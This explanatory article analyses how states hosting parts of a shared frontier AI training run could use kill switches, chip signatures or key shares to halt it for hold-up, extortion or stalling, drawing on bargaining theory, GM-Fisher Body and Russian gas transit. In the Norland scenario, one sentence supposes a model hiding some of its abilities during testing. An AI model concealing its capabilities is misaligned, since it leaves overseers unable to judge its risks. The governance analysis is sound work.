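# Hold-up and extortion by states that can halt a shared AI training run

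## How could a host state stop a shared training run?

In a shared training run, several states together produce one advanced AI model. They pay for it or govern it jointly, and they spread the computers it runs on, or the cryptographic keys it needs, among their territories. A host is a state that has some of the computers on its territory or holds one of the keys. The sponsor is the state, company or joint body that has funded the run and needs it to finish. Several published designs would give a host a veto, meaning it could stop the run, or keep it from continuing, without the others' consent. The veto is meant as a safeguard, so that a host can halt a run that has become dangerous or that another member is trying to take for itself. But a government could also use it to demand money or favours, to slow a rival, or to block everything until it got its way.

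No shared run of this kind has been reported, so the evidence on how hosts would behave comes from bargaining theory, design proposals, and comparison with older vetoes such as a transit country's control of a gas pipeline. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), a French presidency press release of 2 December, announced the closest project, the European Future AI Lab. Seven countries back it, with public computing time and €800 million of private commitments over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). The lab should start work in the second quarter of 2027, as Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports, so there is nothing to halt yet. The lab also might not split a training run across countries in a way that lets each government stop it.

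### What a halt interrupts, and why states might split a run

A current AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called its weights. Training is a long calculation that repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model does well on vast amounts of data. A frontier training run aims to produce a model at least as capable as the best in existence. It takes so much arithmetic that engineers link thousands of specialised chips into a cluster. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) defines a cluster as any amount of computing power that can be treated as a single system, even if its parts are far apart. The product of the run is the finished weights, and anyone who has a copy of them and enough chips can run the model.

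Engineers periodically save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the current weights and the other data needed to resume training from that point. Checkpoints matter a good deal to a host's bargaining position because they preserve the work done before a halt. A sponsor that has a recent checkpoint it can read, and machines elsewhere to load it on, can resume the run after losing some time. If it lacks either, the host decides how long the halt lasts.

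Engineers would prefer to keep the chips in one place, where they can exchange results quickly, and the plainest reason to split a run is money. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) projected that a run of 10²⁹ arithmetic operations would be possible by 2030. It would use tens of millions of chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, and cumulative investment would reach hundreds of billions of dollars. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI on its own, and that such states can keep some technological independence only by working together.

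Cheap industrial power is also a reason to put Belfield's 2030 cluster in Canada, France or Scandinavia. The cluster would draw about 5 gigawatts, roughly what a city of a million people uses.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry estimate that the United States already has about 54% of the world's computing capacity. If a joint project put all its machines there too, nothing physical would prevent a future US government from taking the model once it became valuable. Partners who fear this will want to keep some of the machines, or some of the keys, in their own countries.

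Splitting a run across distant data centres looks technically possible, though it slows training. Research on distributed training aims to make this work despite slow links between the sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run that needs 100,000 H100 chips, spread across twenty data centres with 5,000 each.

The designers of a shared project can choose whether to give host states a veto over the run. Belfield's preferred project, a partnership of the US government, its allies and the large Western AI companies, would keep every cluster inside the United States under American security. The US government would make decisions, partly because Belfield expects voting or consensus to end in gridlock. Allies would be consulted and could leave. An ally that left could withdraw its money and engineers, but it would have no cluster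 on its territory to shut down.

### Three designs that would create a veto

The most concrete proposal is the philosopher William MacAskill's, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. The project would have about nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus countries essential to the chip industry, for which MacAskill suggests the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries. The leaders of all founding members would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model's weights and give each founder part of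 the key, so that nobody could read the weights unless two thirds of the founders agreed. The stated purpose of both safeguards is to prevent the United States from taking over the data centres after the project has built AGI.

MacAskill calls the note work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong. The strength of the veto depends on whether a kill switch would stop one site or all of them, and whether one leader could use it alone, but the note specifies neither. A footnote to the newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, offers a milder variant in case the United States refuses the first. Each founder would own a fixed fraction of the chips and could destroy only that fraction if it thought that others were breaking the agreement. MacAskill describes this variant as less of a constraint on the United States, which suggests, but does not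 establish, that the main design reaches beyond each founder's own machines.

The voting rules do not fill the gap. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, the other founders 15% between them, and the remainder would go to countries that join later or stay in good standing. Most decisions would need a simple majority, but major ones would need two thirds of the votes. The major decisions include which company does the work, when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, and how to enforce the project's agreements, but not whether to halt the run. A halt that punishes a breach could perhaps count as enforcement, but a halt for safety has no obvious place on the list. On paper, then, stopping or restarting the run would be an ordinary decision that the United States could carry with its own votes. In practice, a leader with a working switch could stop the run regardless of the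 vote. The members would also have agreed not to train large models outside the project without its approval, so a halt would leave them without a frontier run of their own to fall back on.

An older proposal puts the veto at the start of the run. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues described how the makers of AI chips could modify them to begin a large job only after several parties had all signed it cryptographically, each using a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone, including a chip, can check. The parties might be regulators, independent auditors or an international body. Nuclear weapons have a comparable safeguard, the permissive action link, which requires more than one authorised person to unlock them. Belfield calls the chip proposal "akin to distributing a veto". Sastry and colleagues thought it speculative and fit only for extreme risks, and worried about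 the blocking power it would give each signatory. A party that changed its mind after the run began could not stop it unless the chips needed a new signature to continue.

The third design creates that need for fresh signatures. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are a proposed security system for AI chips. Each chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, smaller "guarantee processor" that monitors what goes in and out and can block the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the guarantee processor could require a firmware update at regular intervals, for instance every three months, and shut the chip down if none arrived. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) specifies that the device would accept an update only if enough of the stakeholders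 named in advance had authorised it. If those stakeholders are states, and all of them must sign, then one state can shut down every chip in the system by not signing. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) warns that a signatory could extract excessive concessions, and proposes rules for extending expired permissions.

Such hardware is some way off. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed twenty similar mechanisms and found that enforcement built into the chip was among the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to fully implement on-chip metering, a related mechanism, and that it would then take about 4 more years to spread widely enough.

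### The levers, and how far each one reaches

The designs mix up several powers. Some let a host withdraw its own site from the run while the other hosts keep theirs in, whereas a stop-all switch halts every site at once.

| Lever | What the host does | What stops | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial power | Orders the operator to stop, seals the building or cuts the electricity | The host's own site | At once, or after a legal fight |
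| Stop-all switch | Triggers a switch that reaches every data centre | Every site | At once |
| Refused signature | Declines to approve the run, or an update that the chips need | Every chip under the rule, if the rule requires all signatures | Before the start, or when the current permission runs out |
| Withheld key share | Keeps back its part of the key to the weights | No site directly; the weights stay locked if enough holders refuse | When somebody next needs to unlock them |

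Of the means of stopping a shared run, only territorial power already exists. International law recognises a state's authority over what happens on its territory, but Richardson and colleagues stress that claiming jurisdiction over a data centre is not the same as controlling it. Control depends on enforcement power and on the cooperation of the company that operates the site, which may answer to another government. In their sample of 775 data centre projects outside the United States, American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by investment value. These figures are rough, since over a third of the value had no identifiable operator. If a host orders a foreign company to shut down a cluster, the company's home state may order it to keep the cluster running. Cutting the electricity is cruder but surer, because the host can disconnect the site from the grid without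 help from anyone inside, and backup generators will not sustain a frontier run for long.

How much a withdrawal delays the run depends mostly on the state's share of the chips. If the eight founders other than the United States split their half of MacAskill's computing evenly, each hosts 6.25% of the total. When one of them withdraws, the run will probably stop for a while, because chips that train a model together must keep exchanging results. Engineers then reload the last checkpoint on the remaining machines. If speed is proportional to the number of chips, the rest of the work takes 1/0.9375 times as long, or about 7% longer. If the United States withdraws its half, the rest takes twice as long. These figures assume that the remaining sites can take over the work smoothly, and a site with unique data or equipment would matter more than its share of the chips. Even so, a small host that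 can only withdraw its own chips is mainly a nuisance, whereas one with a switch that stops every site can deprive the sponsor of the whole run for as long as the halt lasts.

Withholding a signature stops a run more slowly than using an off switch, and gives more warning. If each permission lasts three months, a host that refuses further renewals the day after an update leaves the sponsor almost three months to negotiate or finish the run. A single state's refusal stops nothing if a majority of signatures is enough, but if every state must sign, it eventually stops every chip the rule covers, including chips on other states' territory.

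The threshold matters in the same way for key shares. MacAskill's design requires two thirds of the nine founders, or six, to unlock the weights, so it takes four refusals to keep them locked, and a single host can't do so by withholding its share. Forethought's newsletter edition names Shamir's Secret Sharing as one way to divide the key. For a threshold of six, the key is the value at zero of a polynomial of degree five, and each founder receives one other point on that polynomial. Any six points determine the polynomial and therefore the key. Five points are equally consistent with every possible key, so five founders who pool their shares learn nothing about it.

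A missing share does not turn off any chips, so a run in progress could continue without it. The share matters when someone wants to copy the weights, deploy the model, or resume from an encrypted checkpoint. If the encryption covered checkpoints as well as finished weights, a host could use a switch to stop the run within a minute, and the sponsor would then need six founders to agree before restarting it anywhere. Three governments sympathetic to the host could make the stop last by withholding their shares.

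### One halt, four possible motives

A hypothetical founding member, Norland, hosts one data centre and has a switch that stops every chip in the project. Ten weeks before a training run is due to finish, Norland's prime minister uses the switch and announces a safety review.

Perhaps the prime minister is sincere. Norland's scientists have seen test results suggesting that the model is hiding some of its abilities, and the government wants the run stopped until someone explains the results. This is a safety halt, which a host makes because it believes the run is dangerous. The switch's designers had this use in mind. MacAskill thinks that being able to pause for even a few months at a time during the fastest period of AI progress could be hugely valuable.

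Or suppose the scientists have found nothing, and Norland wants a better deal. It agreed years ago to a small share of the revenue. Since then the sponsor has spent its money on machines and months of training that are worth far less without Norland's consent, and Norland now asks for three times that share. This is called hold-up, which means demanding better terms after a partner has made an investment that is worth much less without the party making the demand.

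In a third version, Norland had sent a private message the week before, offering to leave the switch alone if the sponsor's government dropped a tariff on Norwegian-style salmon farms that had nothing to do with AI. The sponsor refused, and Norland carried out its threat. Extortion is threatening a halt for which the host has no safety reason, in order to win a concession for not carrying it out. It overlaps with hold-up, and a host that demands a larger revenue share under threat of a pointless halt is doing both. Hold-up exploits the sunk investment that makes the sponsor vulnerable, and a host can do that without a sham threat, for example if it would really rather sell its electricity to someone else. In extortion, the halt is useful to the host only as a way to get the concession.

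The last possibility is that Norland is stalling, which means it halts the run to benefit from the delay rather than to be paid. Its national AI programme is six months behind, and each week the shared run sits idle narrows the gap. A payment that would end a hold-up might not end the stalling, unless it exceeded what Norland expects to gain by catching up.

On the first day, the four halts look the same from outside, even in the government's public statements. They may become distinguishable later, since good evidence about the model should satisfy a government with a real safety worry, while one that is stalling will keep finding new questions. This test is hard to apply because a veto-holder needs to know a good deal about a run to judge its risks and, as Sastry and colleagues point out, some of those details may be too sensitive to share. An honest Norland might therefore be unable to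 say exactly what it fears, or the sponsor might be unwilling to hand over the evidence that would reassure it. A government can also have several motives at once. One minister may fear the model, another may want the money and a third may run the national programme, and all of them can vote for the same halt.

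## What is the hold-up problem, and why can a contract not simply forbid it?

Norland's demand for three times its agreed share of the revenue works only because it comes late. If Norland had asked for that much before construction began, the sponsor could have put the data centre in another country. With ten weeks of training left, the sponsor no longer has that choice. Economists call this the hold-up problem and have studied it since the 1970s, mostly in dealings between companies.

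### The money at risk

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, illustrated the hold-up problem with the example of a printing press. The owner installs it for a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day and paying off the purchase takes another $4,000, so the owner breaks even. Once the press is installed, the purchase money is spent, and the owner will accept any rent that beats the alternatives. If a second publisher would pay $3,500 a day, the first can cut its payment to just above that and keep the press, and the owner loses almost $2,000 a day. Without a second publisher, the owner's only alternative is to move the press, which would then be worth the equivalent of $1,000 a day, so the first publisher can take almost $3,000 a day.

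The sum at risk is the quasi-rent, the difference between what an investment is worth in its present use and in its next best use. A quasi-rent can exist without a monopoly in the ordinary sense. Dozens of publishers may have competed for the press before the owner installed it, but moving it now would cost too much.

The press owner could also threaten not to print tonight's edition unless the publisher pays more, since a newspaper has to come out every day. This would break the contract, and a judge might forbid it, but Klein and colleagues considered the threat credible because even a short stoppage is expensive for the publisher. They suggested this may be why newspapers generally own their presses while book publishers, who can wait, generally do not. A frontier training run is more like a newspaper than a book if a rival project is only a few months behind.

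Williamson (1979), in *Transaction-Cost Economics*, also traced such trouble to investments that are worth less outside one relationship. Klein (2009), in *Asset specificity and holdups*, lists several forms of these investments from Williamson's work. Some assets are stuck at one site, as a data centre beside Norland's hydroelectric dams would be. Others are extra capacity that a firm built for a single customer, or skills that staff can use in only one place. Timing can also tie an investment to one partner, as it does for the newspaper.

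### Why the sponsor never builds

Suppose that a shared run costs the sponsor $70 billion and produces a result worth $100 billion if Norland cooperates. If Norland permanently refuses to cooperate, the sponsor can still get $30 billion by selling the chips and reusing what it has learned. The quasi-rent is therefore $100 billion − $30 billion = $70 billion, which equals the cost of the run only by coincidence.

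If the two sides bargain as equals after the sponsor has spent its money, they split the $70 billion at stake evenly. The sponsor gets the $30 billion it could have had anyway plus half of the $70 billion, or 30 + 35 = $65 billion, which is $5 billion less than the $70 billion it spent. A sponsor that foresees this won't start the run, even though the run would have created 100 − 70 = $30 billion of new value.

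| What happens | Sponsor's gain | Norland's gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sponsor builds, and Norland keeps to a fee of $15 billion agreed in advance | +15 | +15 | +30 |
| The sponsor builds, and Norland reopens the terms | −5 | +35 | +30 |
| The sponsor foresees the second outcome and does not build | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Gains in billions of dollars.*

The first two rows have the same total. Norland's $35 billion is a transfer from one treasury to another, which may be unfair, but the run still finishes and the world still gets the model. The economic damage is in the third row, where there is no run. Norland loses there too, because it could have earned $15 billion by keeping its word. It would therefore want to bind itself to the agreement before the sponsor decides, if it could do so convincingly.

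With equal bargaining, the sponsor ends up with the average of the two values, here (100 + 30)/2, or $65 billion, and it builds only if that average covers the cost. A fallback worth more than $40 billion, which a usable checkpoint and spare machines might provide, would make this run worthwhile. If Norland could withdraw only its own chips, the fallback might be $95 billion. The sponsor would then get $97.5 billion and build without much worry.

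The fear of hold-up can also distort a project without stopping it. *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) presents a model in which people invest too little under every ownership arrangement, because later bargaining gives part of each person's return to someone else. Klein and colleagues expected firms to waste money on standby facilities they would not otherwise need. A sponsor might build a second cluster at home for the same reason. *Games in the Eurasian gas supply network* (Ikonnikova, 2007) predicted both underinvestment in gas pipelines and overinvestment, because producers pay for expensive bypasses.

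### How a host's terms harden

The economist Raymond Vernon described the same shift of power between foreign companies and their host governments in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), and called it the obsolescing bargain. Before a company builds a mine, it can choose among countries, so a government that wants the mine offers low taxes and a long concession. Once the mine is built, the company can't move it, and the risk that it would fail has passed. The original terms now look too generous to the government, which raises taxes, demands a share of the ownership, or takes the mine over.

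A government can hold up its partners even if it signed the deal in good faith. The ministers who signed may later lose an election to a party that campaigned against the deal. Klein and colleagues also had governments in mind, and in a footnote they called the relevance of their argument to private investment in politically unstable countries "painfully obvious".

A data centre is less captive than a mine because its chips lose much of their value within a few years, so the host soon needs the sponsor to choose it again for the next generation. A host that wants to stay in the business therefore has a reason to keep its agreements over several generations of hardware. Within a single run, however, the obsolescing bargain still applies fully, because Norland's leverage grows with every month of training that the sponsor has paid for.

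### Why the agreement cannot simply forbid it

It is easy to write a clause in which Norland promises never to use its switch for gain, but hard to write one that would settle a dispute. Economists call an agreement incomplete if the parties can't specify in advance, or prove to a court, everything that will matter.

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, asked who decides matters that a contract does not cover. In their example, a publisher orders a certain number of copies of a book and later wants an extra print run that the contract never mentioned. The owner of the press can refuse, and can therefore charge for agreeing. Grossman and Hart call this power to decide whatever the contract leaves open a residual right of control, and they treat it as the essence of ownership. Norland holds the residual right on its own territory, even if the sponsor owns the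 building and every chip in it, because Norland makes the laws that govern that ownership.

Another weakness of a promise not to abuse a veto is that it depends on motive. The clause must forbid a halt for money but permit the same halt for safety. Hart and Moore distinguish what the parties can observe from what they can verify, meaning prove to an outsider. The sponsor's negotiators may be quite sure that Norland's safety review is a sham, and Norland's ministers may know it is. But private demands leave few documents, so a tribunal would see only a government that says it is worried about a dangerous technology.

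The drafters also cannot list every danger in advance. If the agreement allows a halt only after specific test results, members cannot veto the run over a danger nobody foresaw, which is when they most need the veto. If it allows a halt for any reasonable safety concern, a government can justify one with almost any pretext. A penalty for every halt would remove the need to judge motives, but it would also discourage a government that had honestly found something alarming from stopping the run.

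Even a perfect clause would need someone to enforce it. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between states only if they have accepted its jurisdiction. If a state ignores a judgment, the winner can turn to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block action. Investment treaties give companies a stronger remedy, often letting them take a government to arbitration and win damages. But such cases take years, and damages would not restart the training run.

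Delay weakens enforcement even between companies under a single legal system. Klein and colleagues cite Westinghouse, which cancelled its contracts to supply uranium. Nearly three years later the courts had still not decided the resulting lawsuits, and customers who settled had accepted substantially less than the contracts promised them. A host that can stop a run for ten weeks gains its leverage while the case is pending, so it doesn't need to win in court.

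Fixing Norland's revenue share in advance would not help much either. Hart and Moore point out that profit-sharing agreements have limited value when a party can threaten not to trade at all. Norland can accept that its share is 5% and still refuse to release the switch until someone offers it something else.

### The disputed case of General Motors and Fisher Body

For decades, economists used one example from Detroit to answer the worry that real partners seldom behave as hold-up theory predicts. In 1919 General Motors (GM) agreed to buy substantially all its closed car bodies from a supplier, Fisher Body, for ten years, at Fisher's costs plus 17.6%. The promise to buy only from Fisher protected Fisher, which had to build plants that would be worth much less without GM's orders. The price formula protected GM, which could no longer easily turn to another supplier.

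In the original version of the story, demand for closed cars then soared and Fisher exploited the contract. According to Klein and colleagues, GM thought the price too high, and Fisher refused to put its plants next to GM's assembly lines. By 1924 GM found the relationship "intolerable", and in 1926 it bought Fisher. Klein's later articles went further, claiming that Fisher had deliberately used too much labour and placed its plants far from GM's, because it earned 17.6% on every wasted dollar.

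Coase (2000), in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, checked the records and found that very little of this was true. GM had owned 60% of Fisher since 1919 and bought only the remaining 40% in 1926. Coase's research assistant, Richard Brooks, found that the body plants Fisher built between 1922 and 1925 were near GM's plants in Flint, Lansing, St. Louis, Buffalo and elsewhere. Coase found no evidence that Fisher used wasteful methods, which would also have hurt its sales to other carmakers. Several of the Fisher brothers held senior posts at GM while they were supposedly cheating it. Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber (2000), in *The Fable of Fisher Body*, likewise saw trust between the companies rather than the opportunism described in the standard story.

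Klein gave up the claim about plant locations but still concluded that Fisher had held up GM. Klein (2000), in *Fisher-General Motors and the Nature of the Firm*, argued that the contract worked well for more than five years and broke down when Fisher would not invest in a plant that GM wanted in Flint. Klein (2007), in *The Economic Lessons of Fisher Body-General Motors*, then found an earlier hold-up, in 1922. GM had asked for body plants beside its Chevrolet factories, which the contract did not mention, and Fisher agreed only after GM had paid for half of the investment. Since the price formula stayed the same, Fisher now earned its usual margin on less capital of its own. Klein argues that a successful hold-up need not leave any visible waste, because Fisher only threatened to put the plants in inefficient locations and they were built where GM wanted them once it paid.

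This distinction is sound, and it applies directly to a shared run. If Norland's threat works, no halt happens, and outsiders may never learn of the threat. But the distinction also makes the theory hard to test, since Klein can now read well-placed plants as a sign of successful hold-up. Brooks (2020), in *The holdup game*, objects that the contract never said who should pay for such plants, and that splitting the cost was a reasonable way to fill the gap. Fisher also risked losing other customers by moving production away from Detroit. And if Fisher refused an order, the contract let GM buy elsewhere or build its own plants. Brooks had worked for Coase and is not neutral, but the reading of the contract is persuasive, and Klein's repeated changes to the date and method of the alleged hold-up make his account less credible.

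Brooks and Coase both accept that hold-up can happen and can lead companies to merge. They disagree with Klein about how often it happens, and one story about carmakers in the 1920s can't settle that. Coase thought that contracts and concern for future business were usually enough to prevent it. For example, A. O. Smith, which had highly specialised machinery for making car frames, supplied GM harmoniously for decades. Klein, however, cites a large body of evidence that companies are more likely to merge when their investments are more specific to each other. This suggests that firms take the danger seriously, though it doesn't show how often hold-up happens.

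The case also illustrates how hard it would be to judge a host's motives. Economists had GM's minutes, private letters and sworn testimony from an antitrust trial, and they still couldn't agree whether Fisher was exploiting its partner or protecting its own business. A tribunal with a few weeks to rule on Norland's safety review would have less evidence.

### What companies do about it, and what states cannot

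A company's most thorough remedy is to own both sides of the relationship. After GM absorbed Fisher in 1926, it opened the body plant it wanted in Flint and closed the one in Detroit. But Freeland (2000) argues in *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration* that the Fisher brothers held GM up only after they had become its employees, since GM could buy their factories but not their knowledge. Brooks recounts that in 1934 William du Pont called the brothers' threat to leave together "almost a hold up".

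States can't use this remedy. A sponsor that buys a data centre in Norland still has no control over Norland's parliament, prime minister or police, and Norland can still cut the electricity. The nearest substitute is to keep every machine in the United States, as Belfield's project would, but the other members might then reasonably decline to pay. Grossman and Hart make the general point that giving one party control always takes it from another, which may then be less willing to invest.

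The kill switches in MacAskill's design are in effect a remedy for hold-up in the other direction, by the United States. According to Klein, a similar remedy backfired in Detroit, where a contract clause that protected Fisher from GM gave Fisher power over GM.

In Hart and Moore's model, spreading veto power widely can discourage investment. Their example is a chef who can spend $100 learning to cook for a tycoon who cruises on a yacht, and the meals would be worth $240. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs the agreement of both the skipper and the tycoon, expects a third of the $240, and doesn't learn because $80 wouldn't cover the $100. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef expects half, or $120, and learns. Hart and Moore conclude that no more than one party should hold a veto over an asset. They add that this may not hold when the investment is in physical things instead of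 skills, because joint ownership can then encourage both owners to contribute. A training run is largely a physical investment, so their result is a reason to be careful with vetoes but doesn't rule them out.

Long contracts can reduce the problem by fixing prices, sending disputes to arbitration, and deciding who pays for what. When Coase toured American factories in 1931 and 1932, businessmen told him that a customer would often buy the specialised equipment in its supplier's plant, so that the supplier had less to lose. Norland could similarly reassure the sponsor by paying for part of the run upfront. If it contributed $20 billion, the sponsor would spend $50 billion to get $65 billion and would go ahead. But paying only for the machines on its own soil might not be enough. A host with 6.25% of the chips would contribute about $4.4 billion, and the sponsor would still spend $65.6 billion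 to get $65 billion. The contribution can fall short because a stop-all switch puts the whole investment at risk, however little of it the host has paid for.

The remaining deterrent is reputation. Klein and colleagues reason that a partner will keep its word if the future business it would lose is worth more than the gain from cheating. Suppose Norland earns $5 billion a year from hosting and expects to do so indefinitely. At a discount rate of 10%, that income is worth $5 billion/0.10 = $50 billion today, more than the $35 billion it could take in a hold-up. But a government facing an election might discount the future at 20%. The same income would then be worth only $25 billion, so the hold-up would be profitable.

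Concern for reputation can make parties keep a contract that no court will enforce. The legal scholar Victor Goldberg has argued that the 1919 contract between GM and Fisher was never legally enforceable. In the exchange reproduced in Organizations and Markets' *GM-Fisher* (2008), Klein replied that this hardly mattered, because both companies had treated it as binding. Governments often treat treaties the same way. But this works only if others can recognise a breach. A host that halts for money while citing safety may keep much of its good name, and a host that halts out of real concern for safety may lose some of its own.

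Reputation also fails when both sides know which deal will be their last. Klein and colleagues note that the promise of future business can't protect that deal, and that each earlier deal may then lose its protection in turn. A run that its members expect to produce AGI could look like a last deal, since whoever controls the result might never again need Norland's data centre. But the governments would also deal with each other outside the project. Klein and colleagues observe that the reward for good behaviour can come through apparently unrelated business, and Norland would still want trade, credit and perhaps military protection from the other members after the run.

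## How much could one host extract?

Norland could take $35 billion in the example above because it was the only host, and the sponsor could not finish without it. Most designs for a shared run have several hosts. How much each host can demand depends on whether the run can continue without that host and, if it can't, on how long the sponsor would need to replace it.

### Counting the orders

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is a formula for dividing the gains of a joint project. In the calculation, participants join one at a time, and the one that first makes the group able to finish the run gets credit for the whole gain. Each participant's share is its average credit over all possible joining orders.

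Take a run that needs the sponsor and any m of n hosts. The sponsor is equally likely to arrive at any of the n + 1 places in the queue, so the number of hosts ahead of it is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n. It completes the group if at least m hosts are already there, which happens in n − m + 1 of those n + 1 cases. The sponsor's share is therefore

(n − m + 1)/(n + 1).

In all the other orders a host completes the group. Those orders make up m/(n + 1) of the total, and because the hosts are interchangeable, each of them gets an equal part:

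m/(n(n + 1)).

A reader can check this by hand for two hosts, A and B, either of which would be enough. The sponsor and the two hosts can arrive in six orders. In two of these the sponsor comes first, and the next host to arrive completes the group, once A and once B. In the other four, the sponsor arrives after at least one host and completes the group. So the sponsor gets 4/6 and each host gets 1/6, which matches the formulas. If the run has a single host and can't do without it, the formulas give the host and the sponsor half each, the same split that Norland and the sponsor reached.

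The next table applies the formulas to four hosts. As before, $70 billion is at stake, the sponsor can fall back on $30 billion if it gets no cooperation, and the run costs $70 billion.

| Hosts the run needs, out of four | Share of each host | Each host's take | Sponsor's share | Sponsor's total, with its fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | $14 billion | 20% | $44 billion |
| 3 | 15% | $10.5 billion | 40% | $58 billion |
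| 2 | 10% | $7 billion | 60% | $72 billion |
| 1 | 5% | $3.5 billion | 80% | $86 billion |

If the run needs all four hosts, each takes much less than Norland did alone, but together they take $56 billion, which leaves the sponsor worse off than with one host. The sponsor recovers its $70 billion only if the run needs no more than two of the four.

MacAskill's project would have eight founders besides the United States. Suppose, for simplicity, that the United States is the indispensable sponsor and the other eight are equal hosts. If each host had a switch that stopped every site, the run would need all of them, and all nine countries, including the United States, would get 1/9 of the value at stake, or 11% each. If the hosts had only their shares of the key, and the United States needed five of them to reach the threshold of six, each host would get 5/72, or about 7%, and the United States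 would get 44%. In this calculation, a host's power comes entirely from the rule about how many must agree, so its share of the chips makes no difference.

Hosts could also band together. If four hosts negotiate as one bloc, the bargaining has only two parties, and the hosts get half between them. That is less than the 80% they would get by negotiating separately if the run needed all four. But if the run needs only two of them, forming a bloc raises their combined share from 40% to 50%. Spare hosts therefore protect the sponsor less if the hosts can agree not to undercut each other.

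Real governments do not arrive in random order, so we need another reason to expect their bargaining to follow the formula. Hubert and Ikonnikova (2009), in *Investment Options and Bargaining Power the Eurasian Supply Chain for Natural Gas*, offer two. The first is that the formula balances threats, so neither side can claim that a break would hurt the other more. Suppose the run needs three of four hosts, so that each host gets 15% and the sponsor 40%. If one host leaves for good, the run needs all three that remain, and the sponsor's share drops to 25%. The sponsor and the departing host each lose 15 points.

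The second reason comes from Lars Stole and Jeffrey Zwiebel's bargaining model, in which one essential player makes a separate deal with each partner, and either side can reopen any deal before work starts. The only stable outcome is the Shapley value. Hubert and Ikonnikova thought the model described Russia's negotiations with the countries its gas crosses well, and it would also fit a sponsor that deals with each host in turn.

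### What a spare host is worth

The core, from a different branch of the same theory, gives a much harsher answer. It is the set of divisions that no group of participants could improve on by leaving and working on its own.

Suppose again that three of the four hosts are enough, and that one host, Norland, is to receive 15%. The sponsor and the other three hosts can finish without Norland and share its 15% among themselves. The same is true for any host and any share above zero, so the only division in the core gives everything to the sponsor.

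If the run needs all four hosts, no smaller group can produce anything, so every division of the gain is in the core, including one that gives Norland nearly all of it. Once there is a spare host, no host can demand any of the gain in the core. The Shapley value changes far less. When a fifth host joins a run that needs four, each host's share falls from 20% to 13.3%.

The core is a good guide to how much one host could extract when the sponsor can switch freely between competing hosts, but a poor one when switching takes months or the hosts have formed a bloc. Theory alone can't settle which case a shared run would be closer to. Gas pipelines offer a rough comparison, because there too a sponsor with a valuable product depended on states that could block its route.

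### Testing the two on Russian gas

Hubert and Ikonnikova begin with a simplified network. If Russian gas can reach western Europe only through Ukraine, Russia and Ukraine each get half of the profit. If there is a second, equally cheap route that crosses both Belarus and Poland, Ukraine's share falls to 1/4, Russia's rises to 7/12, and Belarus and Poland get 1/12 each. Ukraine still gets a quarter, even though Russia could manage without it, because the other route needs two countries to cooperate. If Russia could also build an equally cheap pipeline straight to its customers, it would keep all the profit.

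For the full model, they estimated what each group of countries could earn from gas exports to north-western Europe, using the real pipelines, their capacities and the costs of building more. With existing pipelines only, Russia and Ukraine together could earn 92% of the maximum profit, Russia and Belarus 51%, and all three 100%. Ukraine's Shapley value is the average of what it adds across the six orders in which the three countries could join. In one order, Ukraine joins straight after Russia and adds 92 points. In two, it joins last and adds 100 − 51 = 49 points. In the other three, Russia has not yet joined, so Ukraine adds nothing. The average is (92 + 49 + 49)/6, or about 32%.

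They then let the countries build new pipelines, including an expensive one under the Baltic Sea that Russia could use without any transit country. At first they assumed that new pipelines would be ready at once. Under that assumption, the option to build cut Ukraine's share by two thirds, to 10%, even though the existing pipelines were big enough that nobody would build new ones if all the countries cooperated.

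Pipelines take years to build, so Hubert and Ikonnikova took a weighted average of the two results. The result with instant pipelines gets a weight of α = 1/(1 + r)^τ, where τ is the delay in years and r is the yearly rate at which the bargainers discount the future, and the result with existing pipelines gets the rest. With a four-year delay and a 10% discount rate, the weights are about 68% and 32%, which puts Ukraine at about 17%.

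| Assumption about new pipelines | Ukraine's Shapley value | Ukraine's share in the core |
|---|---|---|
| None can be built | 31.8% | 0–49% |
| Ready at once | 10.1% | 0–8% |
| Ready after four years | 16.8% | 0–20% |

*Shares of the profit from Russian gas exports, from Hubert and Ikonnikova.*

To compare these figures with what happened, they estimated what Ukraine gained from its position around 2001 and 2002, counting the gas it received as a transit fee and any discount on the gas it bought for itself. Ukraine's estimated share was 17.0% to 22.4% of the profit, depending on what it would have paid for gas without pipelines to bargain with. Belarus's was 5.7% to 6.5%. The Shapley value with a four-year delay predicts 6.5% for Belarus, while the core allows it at most 5%.

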